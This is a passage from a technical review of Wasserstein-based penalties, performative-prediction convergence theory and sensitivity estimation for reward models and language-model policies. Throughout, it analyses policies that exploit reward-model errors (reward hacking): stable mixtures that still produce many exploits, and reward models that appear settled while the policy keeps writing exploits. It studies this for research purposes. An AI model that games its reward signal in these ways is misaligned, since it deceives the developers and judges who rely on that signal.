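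They checked whether the Wasserstein penalty tracks changes in the meaning of whole responses, as measured by BERTScore, a similarity score based on another network's embeddings. The penalty's correlation with BERTScore was 0.22 on summarisation and 0.17 on dialogue, compared with 0.17 and 0.02 for KL. Even the highest of these correlations accounts for only about 5 per cent of the variation in BERTScore. During training on summarisation, the Wasserstein and KL penalties had a correlation of 0.92, so they mostly responded to the same shifts.

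### A small penalty for a reversed answer

The distance between two tokens can be small even when the resulting texts differ greatly. Suppose the reference model, asked whether a bridge is safe, answers "No" and explains why, while a trained policy starts with "Yes". The penalty includes the distance between "No" and "Yes" once. At every later position, it compares the two models after the same opening, "Yes", and the reference model would probably also explain why the bridge is safe. If the two models agree from then on, the rest of the answer adds nothing to the penalty.

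KL also adds up differences position by position, but its penalty for "Yes" is large if the reference model almost never writes it. The Wasserstein penalty is small if the vectors for "Yes" and the reference model's usual answer are close, and vectors for opposites often are.

One of the published examples contains a reversal of this kind. In the original post, a driver passes through the gate of an apartment complex, and the gate comes down and blocks a tailgater. The summary from the Wasserstein-trained model has the gate "raised up blocking him out". GPT-4 still preferred it to the KL-trained model's summary, which invented a minor collision. That preference was reasonable, but a higher win rate doesn't show that the penalty prevents reversals. It also doesn't show that the penalty prevents exploits, since GPT-4 may approve some of them.

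### A Wasserstein penalty doesn't make the policy smooth

Unlike a KL penalty, an exact Wasserstein penalty doesn't ensure that the best policy changes smoothly with the reward model. Suppose the reference model always writes the honest answer a, and the penalty is τ times W1 over complete answers. Switching to the exploit b incurs a penalty of τ·d(a, b), so the best policy writes only a until b's reward exceeds a's by more than that, and then writes only b. Because the policy jumps, it has no finite ε under any of the metrics in the bridge example.

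The metric determines how large a lead the exploit needs before the policy switches to it. With τ = 1 and the distances used earlier, that lead is 0.005 under edit distance, 0.3 under embedding distance and 1 under behavioural distance. Increasing τ to 200 would raise the edit-distance threshold to 1, but a harmless paraphrase at distance 0.6 would then need a lead of 120. A developer therefore can't compensate for a bad metric by strengthening the Wasserstein penalty.

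Smoothing removes the jump. If r(z′) is the reward for output z′, the best plan moves probability from z to each z′ in proportion to

exp(λ(r(z′)/τ − d(z, z′))).

The fully optimised policy is as sensitive to the reward as a KL-penalised policy at temperature τ/λ, so the earlier sensitivity bound applies with τ/λ in place of τ. In Na and colleagues' settings, τ/λ is 0.0005 for summarisation and 0.000005 for dialogue, compared with KL penalty strengths of 0.005 and 0.001. For a single choice of token, the bound is therefore 10 times as high as with KL on summarisation and 200 times as high on dialogue. Their training runs made one pass through the data and probably stopped well short of full optimisation.

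### Cutting off unlikely tokens

*Geometry-Aware Decoding with Wasserstein-Regularized Truncation and Mass Penalties for Large Language Models* (Gholami Davoodi, Rezazadeh and colleagues, 2026) describes Top-W, a rule for generating text from a trained model. At each step, Top-W discards some of the possible next tokens and samples from the rest. It chooses which tokens to keep by minimising W1 between the distributions before and after the cut, with further terms that favour low entropy and high total probability among the kept tokens.

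Their metric also comes from the model's token embeddings. They scale each vector to length 1, subtract the average vector, divide each coordinate by its standard deviation and take the Euclidean distance. The division, known as whitening, keeps a few high-variance directions from dominating the distance. Miao and colleagues' Mahalanobis distance also limits the influence of such directions, but it accounts for correlations between coordinates too.

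Gholami Davoodi and colleagues note that rescaling the metric does no harm if the weights on the other two terms change with it, but they used the same weights for three models. Whitened vectors with more coordinates are typically further apart, so the same weights can produce different trade-offs in different models.

The implemented algorithm also uses the geometry differently from the original objective. Suppose "cat" has probability 0.8 and "kitten" and "table" have 0.1 each, with "table" at distance 1 from both other words and "kitten" at 0.2 from "cat". Discarding "kitten" gives a W1 of 0.03, while discarding "table" gives 0.1. The other terms are equal, so the objective favours keeping "table". But the algorithm gives higher scores to tokens close to those already kept, so if it starts with "cat", it ranks "kitten" above "table". Good results from the algorithm are therefore weak evidence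 for the Wasserstein objective or its metric.

On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, Top-W had the best accuracy in 13 of 15 combinations of model and sampling temperature. It did particularly well when the sampling was very random. At the highest temperature, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model solved 73.1 per cent of the problems with Top-W and 39.4 per cent with Top-H, an earlier rule based on entropy. Top-W's objective becomes a relaxed version of Top-H's if all tokens are equally far apart and the reward for keeping probability is zero. The experiment changed both the distances and the reward, so the embeddings may not explain the whole improvement. The parameter sweeps varied the weights but kept the metric fixed.

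### Distances between whole texts

*When Sample Selection Bias Precipitates Model Collapse* (2026) studies models that train on earlier models' outputs and gradually lose diversity. Qiao, Du and colleagues select synthetic training data by estimating how much each sample adds to the Wasserstein distance from real data. For text, their ground metric is word mover's distance, which they call "semantic transport distance". They chose it because Euclidean distances between word counts often miss similarities in meaning. The main experiments use images and simulated Gaussian data, so they don't test this choice.

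Their theory allows the metric to fail on some pairs of inputs. It bounds a model's error on real data by assuming that, for all but a fraction δ of input pairs, the correct outputs differ by at most a fixed multiple of the distance between the inputs. If word mover's distance puts a statement and its negation at distance zero but their correct outputs differ, that pair counts as an exception. The bound gets worse in proportion to δ. The same proof uses a different metric for predicted words, under which any two different words are equally far apart.

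The image metric of Qiao and colleagues includes labels, as a metric for reward-model data also must. The distance between two labels depends on how much the images with those labels differ in their average and covariance. Setting the distance between "preferred" and "rejected" in the same way would make it the same for every pair of responses, whereas under the loss-induced distance d* it depends on how much the two responses differ.

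Kornhardt, Piening and colleagues (2026) note in *SOL* that text sequences have "no natural semantic ground metric". They represent each text by the vectors that a fixed language model computes for its tokens in context. Comparing two collections of texts is then a nested transport problem, as with word mover's distance.

To make this affordable, they project all the vectors onto a random direction and sort the values within each text. A random weighting turns each sorted list into a single number, so each collection becomes a list of numbers that is easy to compare with the other. SOL averages the squared differences over many random directions and weightings. (It is therefore a relative of W1 and can't simply replace it in the convergence theorem.)

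This representation works for texts of different lengths and keeps reordered phrases such as "cat on a mat" and "mat under a cat" close together. For a reward model, this closeness could be a drawback, because reordering words can also reverse who did what. If the language model never gives two different texts the same final vector, SOL is zero only when the two collections are identical, but it can still be very small when they differ in a way that matters.

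Kornhardt and colleagues tested the choice of vectors more directly than the other three groups. They compared SOL's ranking of eight text generators with rankings based on human judgements. The rank correlation with judgements of how human-like the texts seemed was 0.881 using vectors from GPT-2 Large, 0.929 using OLMo2 1B and 0.952 using Dream 7B. With only eight generators, the difference between 0.881 and 0.952 is equivalent to correcting about three swaps between neighbours in the ranking. They recommend Dream, partly because it responds more evenly to changes at different positions in a text.

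SOL also detects a policy that repeats itself. Kornhardt and colleagues gradually replaced 3,000 real texts with copies of a single one. Generative perplexity, a common score based on how predictable the texts are to another model, improved from 14.1 to 8.9, while SOL rose sharply. SOL would probably rise similarly for a policy that repeats one exploit, but it would also rise for a policy that repeats one good answer.

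| Method | Unit compared | Ground metric | Stated reason | Alternatives tried |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wasserstein penalty (Na and colleagues) | Next tokens | Euclidean distance between token embeddings | Tokens with similar meanings should be close | Cosine distance and a larger model's embeddings |
| Top-W (Gholami Davoodi and colleagues) | Next tokens | Euclidean distance between whitened token embeddings | Nearby tokens have similar roles, and whitening limits the influence of high-variance directions | Equal distances between tokens, in theory only |
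| Data selection (Qiao and colleagues) | Whole texts | Word mover's distance | Distances between word counts miss similar meanings | None for text in the main experiments |
| SOL (Kornhardt and colleagues) | Whole texts, as clouds of token vectors | Wasserstein distance between clouds, approximated by random projections | Works for different lengths and keeps reordered sentences close | Vectors from several language models, checked against human rankings |

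## Can convergence be guaranteed without a distance between outputs?

Yes, but without a chosen distance, a guarantee either needs more assumptions about how the outputs change or gives a weaker result than a single stable reward model. The most general guarantee needs no assumptions about the outputs, but it gives only a stable mixture of several reward models, and such a mixture can lead to any share of exploits.

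### A bounded loss in place of a smooth one

The theorem of Perdomo and colleagues requires the loss gradient to vary smoothly from one output to another, which is hard to check for text. Li and Wai (2024), in *Stochastic Optimization Schemes for Performative Prediction with Nonconvex Loss*, offer an alternative that only requires the loss to stay between −ℓₘₐₓ and ℓₘₐₓ. In return, they measure the shift in the data by total variation:

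TV(D(θ), D(θ′)) ≤ ε‖θ − θ′‖.

This is still a Wasserstein condition, with the 0–1 distance as its ground metric. A loss within these limits can't differ by more than 2ℓₘₐₓ between two outputs, so it is Lipschitz with constant 2ℓₘₐₓ under the 0–1 distance. The developer no longer has to choose a metric, but the 0–1 distance treats a harmless paraphrase as just as large a change as an exploit.

If the diameter is the largest distance between any two outputs, the three common measures of shift obey

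W1 ≤ diameter × TV ≤ (diameter/2) × √χ².

The second inequality can be loose when rare outputs become common. In the earlier example of a policy that writes an exploit 1 per cent of the time, moving a probability of 0.2 from weak to good answers gives a TV of 0.2, and half of √χ² is also about 0.2. Moving 0.1 from weak answers to the exploit gives a TV of 0.1, but half of √χ² is 0.51. A bound on χ² also bounds TV, which in turn bounds W1 when the diameter is finite, but the reverse implications need not hold.

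Li and Wai consider a developer who takes one gradient step on one fresh sample, deploys the result and repeats. They look at the average loss gradient of a model on its own data, which is zero at a stable model if there are no constraints on θ. After T deployments with steps of size 1/√T, the expected squared length of this gradient, for a model picked at random from the run, is at most

A/√T + 8ℓₘₐₓε(σ + 2ℓₘₐₓε).

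Here A depends on the starting point and the loss, and σ is the standard deviation of the sampled gradients. The first term vanishes as T grows but the second remains, so the theorem guarantees an approximately stationary model, with an error that grows with ε. If the developer can compute gradients exactly, σ is zero and the remaining error is proportional to ε². Taking many gradient steps between deployments also reduces the error to order ε².

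The theorem doesn't require a convex loss, so it can apply to neural networks. However, a small gradient doesn't guarantee a good fit, because a non-convex loss can be flat at a poor local minimum or at a maximum.

The theorem also doesn't require a threshold like ρ < 1. The earlier refitting example, where the predictions grew without limit (0, 1, 2, 3, ...), doesn't contradict it because the squared error there is unbounded. But the theorem's bound can still be useless. In the bridge example, the TV sensitivity is 4 and the loss is at most 0.5, so the remaining error in the bound is 64 even with exact gradients, although the squared gradient can never exceed 1.

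Small steps work in the bridge example even though the bound is useless. A step of size s multiplies a small deviation from the stable model by 1 − 5s, so each step of size 0.1 halves the deviation, whereas a full refit multiplies it by −4. But the developer has to train a new policy after every small step.

In Li and Wai's simulation with a linear classifier, the gradient fell quickly and then levelled off, at a higher value when the feedback was stronger. For a spam filter with 3,421 parameters, the strength of the feedback made little visible difference. Li and Wai suspect this was because of how they simulated the spammers' reactions.

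### Measuring a change in the model by its predictions

The classical theorem measures the change in a model by the distance between parameters. This fits neural networks badly, because different parameters can give the same scores, and a policy responds only to scores. Mofakhami, Mitliagkas and Gidel (2023), in *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks*, measure the change by the predictions. If f and f′ are the prediction functions of two models, their condition is

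χ²(D(f′), D(f)) ≤ ε‖f − f′‖²,

where ‖f − f′‖² is the average squared difference between the predictions on the data that existed before any deployment.

The loss then has to be strongly convex only in the prediction, as squared error is, however complicated the network behind it. Let γ now be this curvature, and let M be the largest gradient of the loss with respect to a prediction. Each refit multiplies the distance between two models' predictions by at most

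√(Cε) × M/γ.

The constant C limits how much rarer an input can become after deployment. If the probability that a policy gives an honest answer falls from 70 per cent to 0.7 per cent, C may have to be as large as 100, which makes the factor ten times larger. The theorem also assumes that the developer can use the average of any two available prediction functions. Networks of a fixed size don't satisfy this assumption, so for squared error Mofakhami and colleagues prove a second version with twice the factor, in which refitting converges to a neighbourhood of the stable model. The neighbourhood shrinks as the network gets better at approximating the ideal predictions.

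The logistic loss, which is the usual loss for reward models, is less convenient than squared error because it flattens out when the reward model is confident. If the scores of two responses differ by up to 5, its curvature can be as low as 0.0066, while M is close to 1. Guaranteeing convergence would then require √(Cε) to be below about 0.007.

A larger problem is that χ² divides by the old probability, so it is infinite when an output that had zero probability gains some. In the bridge example, the policy writes only exploits at θ = 0.625 and writes the honest answer 2 per cent of the time at θ = 0.62, so χ² for the move from the first model to the second is infinite. W1 for the same move is 0.02 under behavioural distance and 0.0001 under edit distance, because it depends on how far the probability moves and not on the destination's old probability.

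A policy trained with a KL penalty gives nonzero probability to every text that its reference model might write, although χ² can still be very large. Sampling rules such as Top-W discard unlikely tokens, which reduces the probability of some texts to exactly zero.

Mofakhami and colleagues show that W1 can't simply replace χ² in their theorem. In their counterexample, refitting alternates between two models forever, however small the W1 sensitivity ε is. As in the bridge example, the cause is how fast the loss gradient changes between inputs. Their theorem limits the gradient's size but not this rate, which grows in proportion to 1/ε in the counterexample, so the product of the rate and the sensitivity never becomes small. A bound on the gradient's size is enough for χ² or TV, but W1 also needs a bound on how fast the gradient changes.

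The paper's main application is a platform that rejects some posts, after which the users who wrote them try again. The simulation draws a post from a fixed pool, rejects it with probability f(x) + δ, and replaces each rejected post with a new draw from the same pool. The factor in the theorem is (1 − δ)/δ, or twice that for networks of a fixed size. Tests on credit data with a small network agreed with this, converging at δ = 0.7 and δ = 0.9. But because replacements come only from the original pool, no new posts ever appear, whereas a policy that discovers an exploit may produce text that was practically absent before.

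Khorsandi, Gupta and colleagues (2024), in *Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction*, remove C from the factor by measuring the difference in predictions on the data that the deployed model induces. They also prove that the new factor and ρ in the original theorem are both the best possible for refitting on the latest data. By their analysis, averaging the last two rounds of data raises the limit on the factor from 1 to about 1.155 when C is close to 1.

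Averaging can help much more in a particular system. In the bridge example, averaging the last two rounds reduces the growth of a small deviation from a factor of 4 per round to about 1.4, and averaging five or more makes the deviation shrink to zero. Averaging helps here because each refit overshoots the stable model, so the errors partly cancel. If every refit moved further in the same direction, averaging would only slow the drift.

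### When a single stable model is out of reach

The hardness result from Anagnostides and colleagues, mentioned earlier, limits what any of these refinements can achieve. They prove it for squared error and data that depend linearly on the model, so the limit applies even to simple systems.

The basic idea is to hide a difficult problem inside the refitting rule. Let each model x bring about a single data point g(x), and choose the loss so that refitting replaces x with g(x). A stable model is then a fixed point of g. Take any function T whose fixed points are hard to find, and set

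g(x) = (1 − λ)x + λT(x)

for a small λ. The fixed points of g are exactly those of T, but g moves each model only a small part of the way towards T(x). Its Lipschitz constant, which equals ρ here, is therefore barely above 1.

An approximate fixed point of g is a worse approximation for T, so the closer ρ is to 1, the smaller the allowed error must be for the problem to be hard. For an error of 0.001, finding a stable model is already PPAD-complete in general at ρ = 1.07, so an efficient method for it would also find Nash equilibria efficiently. Anagnostides and colleagues also prove that if a method learns about the system only by refitting, the number of refits it needs grows exponentially with the number of parameters in the worst case. This holds whether or not Nash equilibria can be found efficiently.

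A different ground metric would not help in these examples. The loss gradient is x − z, so the Euclidean distance between two data points is already the loss-induced distance d*, which gives the smallest ρ of any metric.

### Mixtures of models and regret

If a single stable model may not exist or may be too hard to find, a developer can choose at random among several models. A mixture μ of models is stable if no single model would have had a lower average loss on the data the mixture produces. In the Wisconsin dropout system, the education department would draw a model for each student, and the student would respond to that model's prediction. For reward models, a developer would train one policy against each reward model in the mixture and assign each user to one of the policies at random.

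Farina and Perdomo prove that stable mixtures are easy to find, for any distribution map, even one that jumps. Their proof uses regret, a standard quantity in the study of algorithms that learn one example at a time. Suppose an algorithm deploys models θ₁, …, θ_T and sees one data point zₜ from each. Its regret is

Regret_T = Σ ℓ(zₜ; θₜ) − min over θ of Σ ℓ(zₜ; θ),

which is its total loss minus that of the best single model in hindsight. A no-regret algorithm is one whose regret per round goes to zero as T grows, whatever the data. This must hold even if an opponent picks each data point after seeing the latest model. A policy searching for errors in its reward model can't be worse than such an opponent.

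Now let μ give equal weight to all T models, and compare it with any fixed rival θ′.

1. The algorithm chooses θₜ before anyone draws zₜ from D(θₜ). The observed difference ℓ(zₜ; θₜ) − ℓ(zₜ; θ′) is therefore an unbiased estimate of the expected difference on D(θₜ).
2. The estimation errors have an average of zero in every round, whatever happened before, so their expected total is also zero.
3. By the definition of regret, the observed differences add up to at most Regret_T. The rival's expected advantage over the mixture is therefore at most Regret_T/T per round.

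No step compares one model's data with another's. The classical proof needed W1 and a ground metric because it had to make that comparison.

The rate depends on the loss. Let g be the length of the largest loss gradient and R the largest distance between two models. For a convex loss, gradient descent with one step per deployment gives a mixture whose stability gap, the largest advantage of any rival, is at most 1.5gR/√T on average. If the loss is strongly convex, the gap is at most

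g²(1 + log T)/(2γT).

The second bound also holds for refitting from scratch on all past data. When every constant is 1, a gap of 0.01 takes 22,500 deployments in the first case and about 340 in the second. Farina and Perdomo also show that, for unpenalised logistic and squared losses, another algorithm achieves a gap proportional to d·log(T)/T, where d is the number of parameters.

A similar guarantee holds when the data depend on the whole history of deployed models. Unlike the original framework, it therefore covers developers who continue training the previous round's policy. In this case the guarantee concerns the sequence of models the developer actually deployed, since drawing from them again later might produce different data.

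The loss must still be convex in the parameters. Farina and Perdomo give an example in which the prediction θ is between 0 and 1, the outcome always equals θ, and the loss is 1 − (outcome − θ)². Every model then has the highest possible loss on its own data, and every mixture has a stability gap of at least 1/4. The loss of a deep reward model isn't convex either, so the guarantee doesn't cover it. The guarantee does cover a linear head on frozen features, and no longer requires a penalty on the head's weights.

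### The number of deployments

Hundreds of deployments are a lot when each one requires a new policy, and Wolf and colleagues stopped after four. In a follow-up to their work on regret, Farina and Perdomo reduce the number of deployments needed to about d·log(1/error), again without assuming anything about the distribution map.

The method resembles a search by halving. It keeps a region of candidate models, deploys one from near the middle, and estimates the average loss gradient on the resulting data. The gradient shows which direction lowers the loss, and the method discards the part of the region on the other side. Once the region is tiny, the method computes weights for the deployed models that make their mixture stable, without further deployments.

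Suppose the policy in the bridge example is greedy and writes the honest answer when θ is at most 0.5 and the exploit otherwise. Then no single model is stable. Deploying θ = 0.5 produces honest answers labelled 1, so the method keeps the range from 0.5 to 1. Deploying θ = 0.75 produces exploits labelled 0, so it keeps 0.5 to 0.75, and so on. After ten deployments the range is about 0.001 wide. An equal mixture of the model at 0.5 and the nearest deployed model above it is then almost stable, and each further deployment roughly halves the remaining gap.

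With five parameters and an error of one in a million, d·log(1/error) is about 70, while the bound for gradient descent on a convex loss is over two trillion when all its constants are 1. The advantage disappears for large models at moderate accuracy. With 4,000 parameters and an error of 0.01, d·log(1/error) is about 18,000, close to the 22,500 for gradient descent. These figures leave out constants and smaller logarithmic factors. Farina and Perdomo also prove that no method can do much better in the worst case when the error is small compared with 1/d.

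The ground metric matters again if the developer wants to deploy a single model. When the loss is strongly convex and ρ is at most 1, averaging the parameters of the models in the mixture this method finds gives an approximately stable model, even at ρ = 1, where ordinary refitting can fail. Averaging fails for the greedy policy, which has no finite ε. The average of the two models is just above 0.5, where the policy writes only exploits, and refitting on those would return 0.

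### Stable mixtures that produce exploits

In the original bridge example, where the share of honest answers changes gradually with θ, refitting on the latest data ends in a cycle between 0 and 1. An equal mixture of these two models isn't stable. Each model is completely wrong about the answers it causes, so the average loss is 0.5, while a fixed θ of 0.5 would have a loss of 0.125 on the same answers.

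Refitting on all past data works much better. The table compares both procedures from the same starting point, with enough samples per round that sampling noise is negligible.

| Round | θ, using the latest data | θ, using all past data |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.51 | 0.51 |
| 2 | 0.46 | 0.46 |
| 3 | 0.66 | 0.56 |
| 4 | 0 | 0.46 |
| 5 | 1 | 0.51 |
| 6 | 0 | 0.50 |

In the last column θ stays at 0.5 from then on, and half of the answers are exploits in every later round.

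With the greedy policy, the values also approach 0.5 when the reward model is refitted on all past data. Starting from 0, they are 1, 0.5, 0.67, 0.5, 0.6, 0.5 and so on. The reward model barely changes after a while, but the policy still switches every round between only honest answers and only exploits. A developer who watched only the reward model's parameters would think the system had settled. Over many rounds, half of all answers are again exploits.

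The share of exploits can be anything, because it depends on where the policy switches. Suppose it switches at θ = 0.1. Refitting on all past data then brings θ towards 0.1, and since θ is the average of the past labels, only 10 per cent of the answers can be honest. This mixture is as stable as the one in which half of the answers are exploits, and its average loss is lower (0.045 rather than 0.125) because labels that are nearly all the same are easier to predict.

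If the developer stopped refitting at θ = 0.1, the policy would write only honest answers, but the reward model would fit them badly, with a loss of 0.405.

Farina and Perdomo acknowledge that stability does not guarantee good performance, and cite worst-case examples in which a stable solution has the highest possible loss on its own data. Even a low loss would only show that the reward model agrees with the judges, who may approve the exploit.

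## Can the sensitivity of a real system be estimated?

A developer can estimate how strongly a system reacts near the models they have deployed, but samples can't confirm that ε and β hold for every model and every output. The number of samples needed depends heavily on the ground metric. The known bounds require more samples than anyone could collect for a 256-dimensional embedding, but a few thousand judged answers can be enough for numerical labels with a squared loss.

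Almost no one has measured sensitivity on real systems. In a February 2026 survey, Kehrenberg and colleagues knew of no work that had recorded a distribution map by deploying several models. Such a record would cover only the models someone had tried and only one architecture, and collecting it could be expensive or unethical. Researchers instead specify the map themselves or add an invented reaction to a real dataset. In the credit simulation by Perdomo and colleagues, for example, ε is a setting that determines how easily applicants can change their features. Reward models are easier to study because the reaction comes from a training run that the developer can repeat.

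### The direct measurement

To measure ε under a given metric, a developer could proceed as follows.

1. Take two nearby reward models, θ and θ′, and record the distance ‖θ − θ′‖.
2. Train one policy against each, from the same checkpoint and on the same prompts.
3. Sample outputs from both policies and collect the judges' verdicts.
4. Estimate W1 between the two samples and divide it by ‖θ − θ′‖.

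To estimate β, the developer computes the loss gradient of every sampled data point at several values of θ. The estimate is the largest ratio, over all pairs of data points, of the difference between their gradients to the distance between the points. A sample of 1,000 data points has 499,500 pairs.

Two policies trained against the same reward model also differ, because training is partly random. If they are typically 0.05 apart in W1 and the two reward models being compared are 0.01 apart, this randomness alone can raise the estimate of ε by as much as 5. Choosing reward models that are further apart reduces the problem, but it can also hide a sharp change between them by averaging over it. A developer should therefore train at least two policies per reward model and report both the distance between policies trained against the same reward model and the distance between policies trained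 against different ones.

### How many samples W1 needs

Even without training noise, W1 between two samples tends to be larger than W1 between the distributions they come from. For example, two batches of long answers from one policy may have no identical answers, in which case the estimated W1 under the 0–1 distance is 1, although the true value is 0.

Weed and Bach (2017), in *Sharp asymptotic and finite-sample rates of convergence of empirical measures*, study how fast this error shrinks. For data that fill d dimensions, with d above 2, the expected W1 between a sample of size n and its source is proportional to n^(−1/d), so halving the error takes 2^d times as many samples. They also prove that this distance stays close to its expected value, so repeated measurements can agree closely with each other and all be much too high.

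This explains the sample size in the finite-sample theorem of Perdomo and colleagues, mentioned earlier (their Theorem 3.10). In full, refitting in round t needs a number of samples of order

(1/(εδ))^m × log(t/p),

where p is the permitted probability of failure and, as before, δ is the accuracy wanted in θ and m the dimension of the data. The sampling error in W1 has to be about εδ or less, and setting n^(−1/m) equal to εδ gives the first factor. (The theorem also requires ρ to be below 1/2, because half of the allowance goes to sampling error.)

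For a 256-dimensional embedding with εδ = 0.1, the first factor is 10²⁵⁶. Halving δ multiplies it by about 10⁷⁷, and reducing δ by 10 per cent multiplies it by about 500 billion.

The rate depends on the intrinsic dimension, roughly the number of directions in which the data really vary. *Redundancy, Isotropy, and Intrinsic Dimensionality of Prompt-based Text Embeddings* (Tsukagoshi and Sasano, 2025) estimated it for embeddings of 10,000 Wikipedia texts. When encoders were prompted to represent similarity of meaning, the estimates were between 33 and 42, although some of the embeddings had 4,096 coordinates. Even at 33 dimensions, halving the error takes about 9 billion times as many samples.

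Prompts meant for grouping texts by topic gave lower values, from 11 to 26. At 11 dimensions the multiplier is only about 2,000, but an embedding tuned to topics would probably separate "safe" from "unsafe" poorly.

Comparing answers to one prompt at a time helps more. *Understanding Private Evolution as Learning-Augmented Clustering* (2026) reports the intrinsic dimension of a language model's variations on a single medical text, in a 768-coordinate embedding. The dimension was between 10 and 21 for a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model and between 4 and 32 for a small Llama model, depending on how random the sampling was. At 4 dimensions, halving the error takes only 16 times as many samples. If both policies receive the same prompts, the average of the per-prompt distances can be used in place of the overall W1. This average never underestimates W1, but it can overestimate it because it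 doesn't allow probability to move between answers to different prompts.

W1 is even easier to estimate when outputs are tightly grouped. Suppose the largest possible distance is 1 and all outputs lie in k groups of radius Δ. Weed and Bach prove that, in any dimension, the expected error is at most 12√(k/n) for sample sizes n up to k/(4Δ²). With 10 groups of radius 0.001, this holds up to 2.5 million samples, where the bound is 0.024. A metric that puts paraphrases very close together therefore makes W1 easier to estimate, as well as making ε smaller.

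### The worst case may not be in the sample

Both constants are maxima, so searching through samples can only give lower bounds on them. An exploit with a probability of 0.001 is absent from 1,000 samples about 37 per cent of the time (0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37). It takes about 3,000 samples to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing it at least once.

Missing the exploit usually matters more for β than for ε. An output with probability 0.001 can contribute to W1 at most 0.001 times the largest distance, but it may be one of the two outputs that determine β. In the bridge example with a paraphrase, missing the exploit lowers the measured ρ under edit distance from 120 to zero.

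The choice of reward models to test can mislead in the same way. In the bridge example at temperature τ = 1/16, suppose the developer tests two reward models close to θ = 0.8. Almost all answers are already exploits there, so the measured sensitivity under the 0–1 distance is only 0.13, compared with 4 at θ = 0.5. Refitting from 0.8 gives about 0.008, then almost 1, and continues to alternate between values near 0 and near 1, even though the measurement suggested rapid convergence.

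More parameters also mean more directions to test. A pair of reward models that differ in one direction provides little information about the effect of a change in another.

### Sorting labels instead of comparing texts

Some metrics avoid the dimension problem. Suppose, as in the bridge example, that the reward model is a single number θ and the loss is (θ − y)²/2, where y is the judges' label. The loss-induced distance between two outputs is then |y − y′|, so W1 depends only on the labels, however long the texts are.

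In one dimension, the optimal transport plan sorts both samples and matches their values in order. For example, if four answers from the old policy have the labels 1, 0.5, 1 and 0, and four from the new policy have 0, 0.5, 1 and 0, the plan matches the old 0 with a new 0, the 0.5 with the other 0, one 1 with the 0.5, and the other 1 with the 1.

| | Lowest | Second | Third | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
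| Old policy | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| New policy | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Difference | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |

The average difference is 0.25, which is W1 between the samples. Sorting n numbers takes about n log n operations, as Kornhardt and colleagues note in describing SOL, so a computer can do this for millions of answers.

The sampling error is small too. For labels between 0 and 1, the expected W1 distance between a sample and the distribution it came from is at most 1/(2√n), or 0.005 for 10,000 answers. β doesn't need to be estimated, because it is 1 by construction.

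If the labels are only 0 and 1, W1 is the difference between the two approval rates. In the original bridge example, raising θ by 0.1 lowers the approval rate by 0.4. With 1,000 judged answers from each policy, a developer would estimate ε as 4, give or take about 0.4.

This simplification no longer works when the reward model uses features of the text. With a feature vector x and a prediction θ·x, the gradient of the squared loss is (θ·x − y)x. This gradient is a vector, so sorting the labels is no longer enough.

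*Nonlinear Performative Prediction* (Zhong, Liu and Liu, 2025) avoids transport distances differently, by defining sensitivity ε as the change in one average error between the data that result from deploying two models, per unit of difference between the models. The classifier is trained with a penalty, weighted by C, for points on the wrong side of its boundary or too close to it. Refitting converges if εC is below 1, and the developer can choose C.

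The sampling error of an average over n samples is proportional to 1/√n in any dimension. If individual errors have a standard deviation of 1, about 400 samples are enough to estimate the average to within 0.1 with 95 per cent probability. But the definition measures the error in the direction from one refitted model to the other, so the developer has to refit both models first. They could then just compare the distance between the refitted models with the distance between the originals. Lowering C also has the drawback of making the classifier fit its data less closely.

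### Projecting onto lines

The sorting method can be applied to vectors by first projecting them to one dimension, and SOL also relies on projection. The sliced Wasserstein distance averages the one-dimensional distances over many random directions, and the max-sliced distance is the largest one over all directions.

According to *Minimax Confidence Intervals for the Sliced Wasserstein Distance* (2019), the sampling error of the sliced distance shrinks at a rate that does not depend on the dimension. *Statistical, Robustness, and Computational Guarantees for Sliced Wasserstein Distances* (2022) adds that the constants multiplying this rate do depend on the dimension. The textbook *An Introduction to Sliced Optimal Transport* (2025) shows that the sliced distance is also a metric, so it is zero only if the two distributions are identical.

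A small sliced distance is much weaker evidence than a small W1. If every embedding moves by 1 in the same direction in 256 dimensions, W1 is 1, but the sliced distance is only about 0.05 because it averages over random directions, most of which are nearly perpendicular to the movement. The max-sliced distance is 1 in this case, but it can miss differences that appear only when several directions are considered together. *Nearly sharp comparison results for sliced and max-sliced Wasserstein distances* (2026) proves that both the sliced and max-sliced distances become exponentially coarser than W1 as the dimension grows.

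A sliced ε therefore can't replace ε in the convergence theorem, with one exception. The proof uses W1 only to bound the change in the average slope of the loss in one direction, so the max-sliced distance is enough if that slope always depends on a single projection of the data.

### Estimating the feedback itself

Gao and colleagues, whose routing experiment appeared earlier, skip ε and β and estimate the derivative of the refitting map G. It describes how far the next refit moves when the deployed model moves slightly. Their formula is

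∇G(θ) = −H⁻¹ × average of ∇ℓ(z; G(θ)) s(z)ᵀ,

where H is the average curvature of the loss and s(z) is the rate at which the log-probability of z changes with the deployed θ. In the original bridge example, the formula gives −4, the rate at which the share of honest answers changes.

If s(z) is unknown, they deploy one slightly changed model per parameter and fit a function to the resulting changes in the data. The change η has to be small, but if it is too small, sampling noise hides its effect. Their error bound has one term proportional to η and another proportional to 1/(η√n), where n is the number of samples. The two terms balance when η is about n^(−1/4), which is 0.1 for 10,000 samples.

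They tested the estimates in three settings, one of them at two levels of feedback.

| Setting | Parameters | Size of ∇G | Typical error | How they obtained s(z) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated lending, weak feedback | 1 | 0.008 | 0.006 | Estimated |
| Simulated lending, strong feedback | 1 | 0.57 | 0.03 | Estimated |
| Support for school students, simulated outcomes | 4 | 0.13 | 0.04 | Known formula |
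| Choice between fast and slow answers by a language model | 5 | 0.07 | 0.01 | Known formula |

The results yield confidence intervals that include errors inherited from earlier rounds. In the lending simulation with strong feedback, nominal 95 per cent intervals contained the stable model 97 per cent of the time when they included the inherited errors and 92 per cent when they did not. An interval from a single fit to the first round's data contained it only 4 per cent of the time.

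The full method, which estimates s(z) from changed deployments, has been tried only on a simulation with one parameter. A reward model with a 4,000-parameter head would need 4,000 extra policies per round. The calculation is simpler if a policy fully optimises a KL-penalised reward, because s(z) is then the difference between the gradient of the reward for z and the average of that gradient over outputs, all divided by τ. But real policies often stop well short of that optimum.

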